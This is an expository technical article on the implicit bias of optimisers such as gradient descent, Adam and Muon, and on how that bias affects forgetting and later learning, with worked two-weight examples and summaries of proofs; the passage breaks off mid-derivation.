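# The implicit bias of gradient-based optimisers and its effect on learning from later data

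## What an optimiser's implicit bias is, and what counts as later data

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called weights, and training is a search for weights that fit a set of examples. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well. The optimiser, which is the procedure that carries out the search, reaches some of these settings far more readily than others, although nothing in the training objective favours them. This tendency is the optimiser's implicit bias. Researchers have studied it mostly as a possible reason why networks do well on examples outside their training set. A newer question is whether it also affects how fast a network learns new material when training resumes on different data, and how much of the old material it loses.

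### How an optimiser changes the weights

The loss is a single number that is high when the network's outputs on the training examples are wrong and low when they are right. For a language model it measures how improbable the model made each next piece of the text. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives how steeply the loss rises if that weight alone goes up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its entry, computes a new gradient, and repeats. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes the rule as

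$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. A gradient over the whole training set is expensive, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples, and draws a fresh sample for the next step. Every step is therefore slightly off, in a random direction.

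Adam keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and divides it by a running estimate of their size, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far per step as a weight with large ones. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each step.

Muon takes the averaged gradient for a whole weight matrix and makes its singular values roughly equal. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs along different directions. Muon's update therefore changes the weight matrix about equally in all those directions, whereas SGD would put most of the change into the few directions with the strongest gradient.

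These optimisers cover nearly all current practice, as far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, listed the optimisers behind prominent language models and found a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon in every case where the developer had disclosed one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, although AdamW still trains some layers. Plain SGD is not among the disclosed optimisers, but earlier work on implicit bias dealt mostly with gradient descent, as Gronich and Vardi (2026) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

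### Many solutions with the same loss

Each training example puts a constraint on the weights. If there are more weights than constraints, the examples don't fully determine the weights. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the linear case, where a model with $d$ weights and $n$ examples has infinitely many weight settings that fit the data perfectly once $d$ exceeds $n$.

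Implicit bias can be seen in a model with two weights and one training example. The model's output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the example has input (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ has zero loss, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). If the weights start at (0, 0), the gradient always points along (1, 2), so gradient descent moves along that direction and stops at (1, 2), the point on the line nearest the start. Vardi notes that gradient descent reaches the nearest zero-loss solution in linear regression generally. Adam evens out the step sizes of the two weights, so they rise together and meet the line at about (1.67, 1.67). Neither update rule has a term for distance from the start or for how even the weights are. Both solutions have zero training loss, but on a new input of (1, 0) the gradient descent solution outputs 1 and the Adam solution outputs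 about 1.67.

In a real network, an optimiser's implicit bias depends on the parameterisation, which is how the weights enter the computation. A ReLU, a common type of unit, passes positive signals through and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU by ten and dividing the weights coming out of it by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged but changes its gradients, so SGD will reach a different solution. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats any statement about "the optimizer's implicit bias" as incomplete until it specifies the parameterisation.

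### Penalties and architecture

An explicit penalty is a preference that an engineer deliberately specifies. Weight decay in its classic form adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights, and the engineer sets the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the weights small. AdamW shrinks the weights through the update rule instead of the loss, but the engineer still specifies the shrinkage and its strength, so it belongs with the explicit penalties.

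The suspicion that something else was at work goes back to *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). The paper trained networks of increasing width on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It used no penalty or other device against overfitting, and it avoided single-pass training because that can also limit overfitting. The widest networks did no worse on test images, although they had room to memorise the training examples and were usually expected to do worse. Adding weight decay helped slightly, and larger networks still did better than smaller ones. The paper suggested that the optimisation was supplying some regularisation of its own, but left open what quantity it was keeping small.

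A network's architecture can also explain a bias that seems to come from the optimiser. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about an edge in one corner applies in the others, whichever optimiser is used. Architectures can also have looser tendencies. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks as evidence that the preference for simple functions that many people attribute to SGD can come from the architecture alone. To attribute an effect to the optimiser, an experimenter therefore has to change the optimiser while keeping the network, data and penalties fixed, and compare the results at the same loss.

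### Later data

Language models train in phases, starting with a long pretraining phase on broad text. A shorter fine-tuning phase follows, on a narrower dataset such as example answers to questions. Later data means any data a model trains on after an earlier phase, such as a fine-tuning set or the next dataset in a sequence. Test questions and prompts do not count, because they do not change the weights.

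Phases also differ in how often they repeat their data. Multi-epoch training goes through the same examples many times, often until the loss is close to zero. Single-pass training, which is usual in pretraining, uses each example once. The difference matters for the argument from spare weights. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) trained models of about 420 million weights on up to 8.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or twenty tokens per weight. Wilson also remarks that many language models do not have more weights than data. Such a model never fits its training text perfectly, so the linear example does not apply directly. Two optimisers can still bring the model to the same loss, well above zero, with different weights. For language models, "fits equally well" therefore means only that the losses are equal.

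Three properties of a solution bear on what happens next:

- **Sharpness** is how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Fine-tuning moves the weights, so a solution in a flat region, where sharpness is low, might be expected to lose less of its earlier fit. The ReLU rescaling above can change sharpness without changing a single output, so the measure needs some care.
- **Forgetting** is the rise in loss on earlier data caused by training on later data.
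- **Plasticity** is a network's ability to keep learning new data after earlier training. A network that has lost plasticity may learn a new dataset more slowly than a freshly initialised one.

Even in the two-weight model, solutions can forget unequally. Suppose we train the gradient-descent solution (1, 2) and the Adam solution (1.67, 1.67) by ordinary gradient descent on one later example, with input (1, 0) and target 0. Only the first weight changes, and it goes to zero. The output on the old example, which should be 5, is now 4 for the gradient-descent solution and 3.33 for the Adam solution, so the squared errors are 1 and about 2.8. If the later target is 5 instead of 0, the order reverses, and the errors are 16 and about 11. In both cases, the two solutions had the same training loss and were trained on the same later data with the same optimiser, but they forgot different amounts.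 Which solution is better depends on the later data.

### Three claims in a chain

The case that implicit bias matters for language models rests on three claims:

1. The optimiser reaches certain solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.
2. Those solutions respond differently to later data.
3. That difference explains behaviour seen in language models.

Each of these claims can be false even if the ones before it are true. Two optimisers might differ only in speed. They might reach different solutions, but with differences that disappear early in fine-tuning because the new data and learning rate have a much larger effect. Or the differences might last and be clear in small networks, but be too small, compared with the effect of changing the training data or model size, to account for anything a user would notice. Larger effects on later learning would also need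 separate evidence that the optimiser causes them. One such effect is implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training changes how a model learns from later data.

The step to language models is probably the hardest to test. Switching optimisers often changes the final loss as well, and a model with a lower loss may behave differently simply because it is better trained.

### The case for the optimiser, and the case against

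Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) give the strongest general statement of the account in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, a position paper largely from Google DeepMind. They complain that the field judges optimisers almost entirely by speed, a habit carried over from convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and every sensible method heads for the same minimum. A neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers take different paths, so they can end in minima with different properties.

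(Even the convex picture is a bit too kind to optimisers. Dereich and colleagues studied a problem that amounts to finding the mean of data with two possible values, and proved that minibatch Adam converges to the right answer only if the data have a symmetric distribution.)

Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights from the functions it can reach by training. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, can in principle carry out any computation. But their gradients can shrink to almost nothing over long sequences, so gradient descent may never find the weights for some of those computations. On this view, the optimiser helps determine what a network can express in practice. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to choose and design optimisers for the solutions they produce, even if training is somewhat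 slower. One of their examples scales each weight's update by a power of that weight's size. Weights near zero then hardly move, and the trained network has many that an engineer can delete.

In their other main example, which concerns later data directly, they trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes some account of how changing one weight alters the gradient of another. The networks started from identical weights, with settings tuned separately for each optimiser, and Shampoo gave the best average test accuracy across the three versions. In a second experiment, the network trained on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning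 rate did not remove the gap.

MNIST is a very small problem, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments. Each optimiser also trained the network on every task, so Shampoo's advantage could come from the solution it reached on the earlier digits or from less destructive steps on the later ones. Pascanu and colleagues expect both effects to contribute. Only the first would support the claim that solutions respond differently to later data, and separating the two requires changing the optimiser between phases.

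They answer two objections. The first is that reparameterising the network could achieve whatever a change of optimiser achieves. They do not dispute this, but reply that some biases are easier to build into the optimiser, and that anyone fine-tuning a finished model can still change the optimiser even though the architecture is fixed. The second is that a system should learn what it needs from data, without hand-built preferences. They reply that every training method already has biases, so people may as well understand the ones they are using.

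The opposing view is that architecture and data matter more than the optimiser. Writing from OpenAI, jbetker (2023) went as far as attributing a model's behaviour to its dataset alone in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*. Wilson argues that good solutions vastly outnumber bad ones in large networks, so finding one takes no special optimiser. Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a version of this for randomly drawn weights in *Deep lifts*. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pretraining data largely determined the relation between a language model's training loss and its loss on other tasks, while optimiser settings made almost no difference.

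That last result covers only learning rates, schedules and amounts of weight decay under AdamW. Mayilvahanan and colleagues meant to compare Adam with AdamW, but most of their Adam runs failed to converge and they left them out. They tested models with the weights held fixed, and Wilson's argument is likewise about generalisation after a single round of training. Two models could match on every such test and still behave differently once training resumed.

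## Proofs in models simple enough to solve

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, researchers can often work out exactly which solution an optimiser will reach. These proofs are the strongest evidence that changing the optimiser changes the solution as well as the speed of training. A few also cover what happens when training moves on to a second dataset. The two-weight model from the previous section, with input (1, 2) and target 5, is enough to show how most of the proofs work.

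### Why gradient descent stays close to its start

With squared error, the gradient on one example is the error multiplied by the input:

$$\nabla_w \tfrac{1}{2}(w\cdot x - y)^2 = (w\cdot x - y)\,x$$

So every update is a multiple of an input vector, or a sum of such multiples if it uses several examples. However long training runs, the total movement from the starting point $w_0$ is a weighted sum of the training inputs, which means it lies in their span.

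Suppose gradient descent stops at a solution $w$ with zero loss, and let $w + v$ be any other solution with zero loss. Both give the same output on every training input, so $v \cdot x = 0$ for each of them. The difference $v$ is therefore perpendicular to all the inputs, and so to the whole movement from $w_0$ to $w$. Pythagoras then gives

$$\|w + v - w_0\|^2 = \|w - w_0\|^2 + \|v\|^2$$

so every other solution is further from the start. When the weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the ordinary length of the weight vector), a result that *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) takes as its point of departure. Minibatches do not spoil the argument, because a minibatch gradient is also a sum of inputs. It only needs steps small enough for training to converge.

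In the two-weight model the span is just the direction of the single input, which is why gradient descent ended at (1, 2).

Sign descent is a simple stand-in for Adam. It keeps the sign of each gradient entry and discards its size, which is what Adam does if its running averages have no memory. Here both entries have the same sign, so the weights rise together to (5/3, 5/3), as they did with Adam. This movement is outside the span of (1, 2). Of all zero-loss solutions, this one has the smallest maximum weight.

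That description does not hold for regression in general, because with more examples the point that sign descent reaches can depend on the step size. According to *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023), gradient descent is the only first-order method known to have a bias independent of step size in both regression and classification.

### Training both solutions on a later example

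Suppose we then train both solutions by gradient descent on a later example with input (1, −1) and target 0, which a solution fits only if $w_1 = w_2$. The gradient-descent solution (1, 2) moves to (1.5, 1.5), and its prediction on the old example falls from 5 to 4.5. The sign-descent solution already has equal weights, so it doesn't move and its prediction on the old example doesn't change.

If the later example is $2w_1 - w_2 = 0$ instead, the gradient-descent solution already fits it. The sign-descent solution doesn't, and training moves it to (1, 2), where the gradient-descent solution is. Its prediction on the old example stays at 5, because the new input (2, −1) is perpendicular to the old input (1, 2) and movement along it can't change the old output. So a solution can change to fit a new example without forgetting the old one. The sign-descent solution does forget if the later example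 is $w_2 = 2$. The gradient-descent solution fits that example too, but the sign-descent solution moves to (5/3, 2) and its old prediction rises to about 5.67.

All these cases follow from one formula. If gradient descent fits a single later example with input $x'$ and target $y'$, the prediction on an old input $x$ changes by

$$\frac{(y' - w\cdot x')\,(x\cdot x')}{\|x'\|^2}$$

The term $y' - w\cdot x'$ is the old solution's error on the new example, and it depends on which optimiser found that solution. The overlap $x \cdot x'$ between old and new inputs doesn't depend on the optimiser, so in this model the first optimiser's bias affects forgetting only through that error.

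### Regression tasks in sequence

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out what happens over a whole series of tasks. They assumed that each task leaves some freedom in the weights, that one setting of the weights fits all the tasks, and that gradient descent runs to convergence on each task without access to the earlier ones. Every phase then moves the weights to the nearest solution of the current task, which is a projection. If $w^*$ is a solution of all the tasks together,

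$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*)$$

where $P_t$ removes whatever part of a vector lies in the span of task $t$'s inputs.

Training on a task projects the difference between the weights and the joint solution. A projection never makes a vector longer, so no task moves the weights further from that solution, but the error on earlier tasks can still rise. In the two-weight model, (5/3, 5/3) solves both $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ and $w_1 = w_2$. Training on the later example reduces the gradient-descent solution's distance from that point from about 0.75 to about 0.24, but raises the error on the old example from 0 to 0.5.

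How much the model forgets depends on the angles between the spans of the two tasks' inputs. Evron and colleagues prove that two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their targets, exactly when each of these angles is 0 or 90 degrees. For an angle $\theta$ in between, worst-case forgetting after one pass is proportional to $\cos^2\theta\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$, which is largest at 45 degrees. If the tasks are nearly parallel, the old solution almost fits the new task, so the weights hardly move. If they are nearly perpendicular, the weights may move a long way, but this changes the old outputs very little.

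Going back and forth between the tasks changes which angle is worst. In the two-weight model with inputs (1, 2) and (1, −1), returning to the old example takes the weights from (1.5, 1.5) to (1.6, 1.7), and a second visit to the later example takes them to (1.65, 1.65). The old prediction is now 4.95, so the extra round has multiplied the error by $\cos^2\theta$, which is 0.1 for these inputs. When two tasks are very similar, $\cos^2\theta$ is close to 1 and each round removes very little of the error. After many rounds, nearly parallel tasks therefore have the most forgetting left. Whether similar tasks interfere more in this model depends on how often they come back.

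The order of tasks matters too. If each task comes only once, some sequences can make the model lose almost everything it learned earlier. Evron and colleagues build such a sequence by making neighbouring tasks very similar, so that each step makes little progress towards the joint solution, and by placing most of the tasks nearly perpendicular to the last. When a fixed set of tasks repeats in a cycle or in random order, forgetting shrinks towards zero under plain gradient descent, without any added method for preserving old knowledge. For random order, forgetting is at most about $9d/k$ after $k$ phases with $d$ weights, however many tasks there are.

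These theorems assume gradient descent in every phase, but the projection formula holds from any starting point. It would therefore still describe a second phase of gradient descent if the first had used Adam, and the condition on angles would protect Adam's solution as well. The formula does not cover a later phase that uses Adam, because Adam's steps are not projections of this kind.

### Classification and the margin

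Language models train on cross-entropy, a loss for choosing between classes, and the argument about the nearest solution does not apply to it. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly. Scaling up weights that separate them always makes the classifier more confident and lowers the loss. The loss therefore approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and there is no finite solution for the weights to be near. But the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and that direction can converge.

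To compare directions, fix the size of the weights and look at the training example with the lowest score for its correct class. That score is the margin, and a classifier with a large margin gets even its hardest example right with room to spare. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent finds the direction with the largest margin. Their assumptions are that the data are separable, that the loss is smooth and falls off exponentially (as the usual classification losses do), and that the step size is fixed and below a certain threshold. The start can be anywhere. After $t$ steps the weights are

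$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

where $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that becomes negligible beside $\log t$, and each $x_n$ has its sign flipped if its label is negative.

The weights approach the largest-margin direction because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its score. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the few examples with the lowest scores. The weights therefore end up as a positive combination of those inputs alone, which is the defining condition for the largest-margin direction.

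The margin converges very slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the gap to the best margin shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest this is one reason training can keep improving a classifier long after it gets every training example right.

### Adam and the largest weight

Which classifier has the largest margin depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Suppose the two-weight model is now a classifier that must give the input (1, 2) a score of at least 1. The shortest weight vector that does so is (0.2, 0.4), in the direction (1, 2). If size is instead measured by the max-norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight, the smallest vector is (1/3, 1/3), in the direction (1, 1). In regression, gradient descent took the first direction and sign descent took the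 second.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam maximises the max-norm margin. The proof assumes separable data in two classes, gradients over the full dataset, a suitable schedule of shrinking step sizes and a starting gradient with no zero entries. With a good schedule, the gap to the best margin closes at a rate close to $t^{-1/3}$, far faster than $1/\log t$. Gradient descent with its steps rescaled to a set length also does much better than $1/\log t$. *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification* (Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extended the result for Adam to any number of classes.

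Both papers leave out the stability constant $\epsilon$ that real implementations of Adam add to the divisor in each update. Its default value in PyTorch is $10^{-8}$. Late in training on separable data, the gradients become much smaller than $\epsilon$, so the divisor is almost exactly $\epsilon$ and only rescales the gradient. Adam then turns into gradient descent and eventually maximises the Euclidean margin, as earlier work had shown. The two theorems are consistent because they describe different stages of the same run.

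Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how many steps separate the stages. With step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the updates start to look like gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to $(\log 1/\epsilon)^2$, which is about 340 for the default $\epsilon$, times a factor that depends on the problem. The classifier is still close to the best max-norm margin at that point. Moving it most of the way to the Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$, and $1/\epsilon$ is a hundred million by default. The change is slow because the weight vector is long by then and needs a large push to change direction, while gradient descent on separable data moves more and more slowly. The max-norm margin therefore seems to describe full-batch Adam better for training runs of realistic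 length. The late drift toward the Euclidean margin can make test accuracy better or worse, depending on the data.

Minibatches are a more serious problem. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), full-batch Adam on random Gaussian data converged to the max-norm direction, but Adam with one example per update ended up closer to the Euclidean direction. The paper proves that per-sample Adam reaches the Euclidean solution exactly on one structured family of datasets. On others, the direction it reaches depends on the data. Sign descent with enough momentum keeps the max-norm bias at any batch size, so it no longer approximates Adam well in this setting. Language models train on large batches that are still a tiny fraction of the data, and it isn't obvious whether this is closer to the full-batch or the per-sample case.

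### Muon and singular values

Muon acts on whole matrices, and the matching measure of size is the spectral norm, the largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that spectral descent, an idealised Muon without momentum that sets every singular value of the update to exactly one, maximises the margin measured in this norm. A small example shows how it differs from Adam. Suppose that the gradient is a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Ignoring the minus sign and the step size, the three methods make these updates:

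| Method | Rows of the update | Singular values | Norm in which it maximises the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 and 1 | Euclidean |
| Sign descent | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 | Largest entry |
| Spectral descent | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | Largest singular value |

Sign descent makes the entries of the update equal, which puts the whole update into a single direction, while spectral descent spreads it evenly over both directions. Adam and Muon therefore do nearly opposite things to the update's singular values here, although people often describe both as evening out the update.

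In practice, Muon only approximates spectral descent, because exact singular values are slow to compute. It divides the gradient matrix by its size plus a constant of $10^{-7}$, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards one. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that with these shortcuts Muon ends up maximising the Euclidean margin, just as gradient descent does. When the gradient is tiny compared with the constant, the matrix that goes into the polynomial is close to zero. The polynomial then multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, about 485 over the five rounds, so it no longer evens them out. Slowly increasing the number of rounds during training fixes this. Removing the constant does not, because a fixed number of rounds can then lead to a direction that is best in neither norm.

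The paper's example is a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, which is almost the same as the two-weight model. The Euclidean solution keeps the two entries in the ratio 2 to 1, and the spectral solution makes them equal.

The evening-out fails completely only when the gradient is several hundred times smaller than $10^{-7}$, which is unlikely ever to happen in a language model whose loss stays well above zero. With the logistic loss, inputs of length one and the default settings, the basic theorem also requires a step size below about $10^{-9}$ (the condition for the exponential loss is much milder). The result is a good reason to distrust statements about where Muon ends up "in the limit", but it is little help in understanding what Muon does to a model during training.

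### Classification tasks in sequence

Moving from regression to classification also changes the theory of forgetting. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier to convergence on one task after another, with a penalty on the distance from the previous weights. As the penalty approaches zero, training on each task again projects the weights, this time onto the region where every example from the current task scores at least 1.

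In the two-weight model, suppose (1, 2) is a positive example and (1, −1) is a positive example in a later task. Training on the later task moves the weights from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.8, −0.2). The score of the old example drops from 1 to 0.4, but the classifier still labels it correctly.

If tasks recur, the weights converge to a classifier that classifies all of them correctly. Its norm can be up to twice the smallest possible, whereas in regression the weights converge to the solution with the smallest norm. When every task is new, forgetting never goes away for some task sequences, as in regression.

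The theorem isn't strictly about implicit bias, because the set-up includes an explicit penalty, though a very weak one. The distinction matters because Evron and colleagues show that dropping the penalty and stopping early gives different solutions. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) removes the penalty and gives each task a fixed number of gradient steps per visit. When the tasks repeat in a cycle, the weights converge to the max-margin direction of all the data pooled together, as though the model had trained on everything at once. In theory, many short visits to each task therefore work better than training each task to the end.

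### Products of matrices and low rank

A network with two linear layers multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. It can't compute anything that a single matrix could not, but gradient descent on the two factors goes to different places. To see why, write a single weight as a product $w = ab$ with $a = b$, and take very small steps. Then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -(a^2 + b^2)\,\mathcal{L}'(w) = -2w\,\mathcal{L}'(w)$$

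so the weight changes at a rate proportional to its own size. Weights that get ahead grow faster, and the others are left near zero.

Suppose that both weights in the two-weight model are products of this kind, with every factor starting at 0.01. The logarithm of $w_2$ then grows twice as fast as that of $w_1$, and training ends at about (0.016, 2.49). Gradient descent on the weights themselves ended at (1, 2). Only the parameterisation differs, since the optimiser, the example and the final loss are the same. If we then trained the weights directly on $w_1 - w_2 = 0$, as before, the prediction on the old example would fall to about 3.75, compared with 4.5 when starting from (1, 2).

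In a product of matrices, singular values compete in roughly this way, and the result tends to have low rank, meaning that few of its singular values are far from zero. Researchers have mostly studied this with matrix completion, which is filling in a table from a few known entries. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) conjectured that, with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, gradient descent finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. That would have made the bias another case of minimising a norm.

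The idea that gradient descent on factorised models minimises the nuclear norm now looks wrong. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) found that when very few entries are known, factorised models recover low-rank tables better than explicit minimisation of the nuclear norm does. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) then gave a case where getting close to low rank makes the nuclear norm grow without limit. The case is a 2 × 2 table with 1 in two opposite corners, 0 in a third, and the fourth entry missing. The nuclear norm is smallest when the missing entry is 0. But the two singular values always multiply to 1, so the table gets close to rank one only if the missing entry grows without limit. Gradient descent from a random start drives that entry towards infinity with probability at least one half.

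Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, propose a replacement for the conjecture. They argue that, under some assumptions about the problem, gradient descent on two factors that start infinitely close to zero is equivalent to a greedy procedure that increases the solution's rank step by step. They use this equivalence to construct further counterexamples to the conjecture. With three or more factors, the effect depends much less on a tiny start, so it is more likely to appear in practice. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) also supports the explanation based on rank. That explanation seems right on present evidence, but it still covers only factorised models that start near zero, and the two-weight model trained directly shows no bias towards low rank.

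### How far the proofs reach

Most of these theorems concern a single layer. The span argument fails with more layers because the direction in which an example pushes the weights then changes as the weights move. Some results cover deeper networks, including Gronich and Vardi's on Adam and Muon. They establish that training approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions for the largest margin, but the margin need not be largest there. Most of the theorems also describe limits that a language model in single-pass training never gets near, so the max-margin results can at best describe a tendency. Nearly all the proofs assume small or shrinking steps, and most use the full dataset for every gradient. Large steps and minibatches themselves affect which solutions an optimiser favours, and Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) work out these effects for Adam in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise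 on the Implicit Bias of Adam*.

An experiment by Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) bears quite directly on whether the nearest-solution picture holds for deep networks. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, they trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of many different scales. If training stays near its starting weights, the result should depend on them, and it did under SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 hardly changed the spread. With Adam, AdamW or Muon at the same learning rate, the spread was only four or five percentage points.

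SGD with a well-tuned recipe (a learning rate a hundred times higher, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images) had no spread. The least-squares results thus carry over fairly well to a deep network when the steps are small and nothing shrinks the weights. These conditions are close to what the proofs assume, but people rarely train networks under them.

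## How step size and sampling noise change what is minimised

Training takes steps of finite size and usually computes each one from a minibatch, and both affect which solution the optimiser reaches. When the steps are small, researchers can write these effects as extra terms added to the original loss, giving a modified loss. Continuous descent on the modified loss follows the optimiser's discrete steps more closely than continuous descent on the original.

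### The correction for gradient descent

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The weights move continuously, and their direction changes as the gradient changes. A real step uses the gradient at its starting point for its whole length, so it leaves the path of the flow. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) works out the consequences of this departure using backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations that looks for a second flow that the discrete steps follow more closely than the first.

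Let $\omega$ be the weights, $C$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the learning rate. In a time $\varepsilon$, gradient flow takes the weights to

$$\omega - \varepsilon\nabla C + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2} H\nabla C + \dots$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives how the gradient changes as the weights move. A gradient descent step stops at $\omega - \varepsilon\nabla C$. To cancel the $\varepsilon^2$ term, add a correction $\varepsilon f_1$ to the velocity of the flow. Over a time $\varepsilon$ it moves the weights by $\varepsilon^2 f_1$, so $f_1$ has to be $-\tfrac12 H\nabla C$. Since $\nabla\|\nabla C\|^2 = 2H\nabla C$, this correction is itself the gradient of something, and the new flow is ordinary descent on

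$$\tilde{C} = C + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\|\nabla C\|^2$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\varepsilon$ differs from gradient flow on the same loss by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$. The difference falls to order $\varepsilon^3$ if the flow follows a modified loss, which adds a penalty on steep places with strength proportional to $\varepsilon$.

A quadratic loss with one weight, $C = \tfrac12 h\omega^2$, gives a quick check of the modified loss. A gradient descent step multiplies $\omega$ by $1 - \varepsilon h$. In the same time, gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{-\varepsilon h}$ on the original loss and by $e^{-\varepsilon h(1 + \varepsilon h/2)}$ on the modified loss. With $\varepsilon h = 0.2$, the three factors are 0.8, 0.819 and 0.803. After ten steps, gradient descent leaves the weight at 10.7% of its starting value, compared with 13.5% for flow on the original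 loss and 11.1% for flow on the modified loss.

With $\varepsilon h = 2.1$ the approximation fails. Each real step multiplies the weight by −1.1, so the weight changes sign and grows without limit, while the modified flow predicts that it shrinks to about 1% of its value in a single step. More correction terms would not help, because the full series for the flow's rate, $h(1 + \varepsilon h/2 + (\varepsilon h)^2/3 + \dots)$, converges only when $\varepsilon h$ is below 1. Above 1, each step jumps over the minimum, which a smooth flow in one dimension can't do.

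The bowl has one minimum, so the correction only changes the speed. To see it change the solution, take the two-factor model that Barrett and Dherin use, with output $abx$. For one example with input 1 and target 1, every pair with $ab = 1$ has zero loss. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant all the way. A real step multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \varepsilon^2 r^2$, where $r = 1 - ab$ is the current error, so unless the steps are very large, each one makes the factors more equal. Starting from (2, 0), training ends here:

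| Learning rate | Final $(a, b)$ | Sharpness there, $a^2 + b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | (2.02, 0.50) | 4.32 |
| 0.4 | (1.83, 0.55) | 3.65 |
| 0.5 | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 |

Barrett and Dherin found the same pattern in their simulations, where larger learning rates led to flatter solutions with smaller weights.

All four solutions in the table compute the same function, but they would respond differently to later data, because a small gradient step on a new example changes the output in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$. The solution from learning rate 0.5 would learn a new target about 40% more slowly than the one from gradient flow.

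The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it leaves the minima where they are and changes only the path to them. Barrett and Dherin point out that it therefore can't help training escape a poor local minimum. They expect a path with gentle slopes to end in a flat region. This is plausible and agrees with their experiments, but the theorem doesn't prove it. They also mention loss surfaces where the prediction must fail because all the minima are equally flat.

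### What minibatches add

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD. They assume that each epoch, or pass over the training set, uses every one of $m$ minibatches once. Let $C_k$ be the loss on minibatch $k$ and $H_k$ its Hessian, so that $C$ is the average of the $C_k$. Each step starts from weights that the earlier minibatches have already moved, and after one epoch the weights are at

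$$\omega_m = \omega_0 - m\varepsilon\nabla C + \varepsilon^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j\nabla C_k + \dots$$

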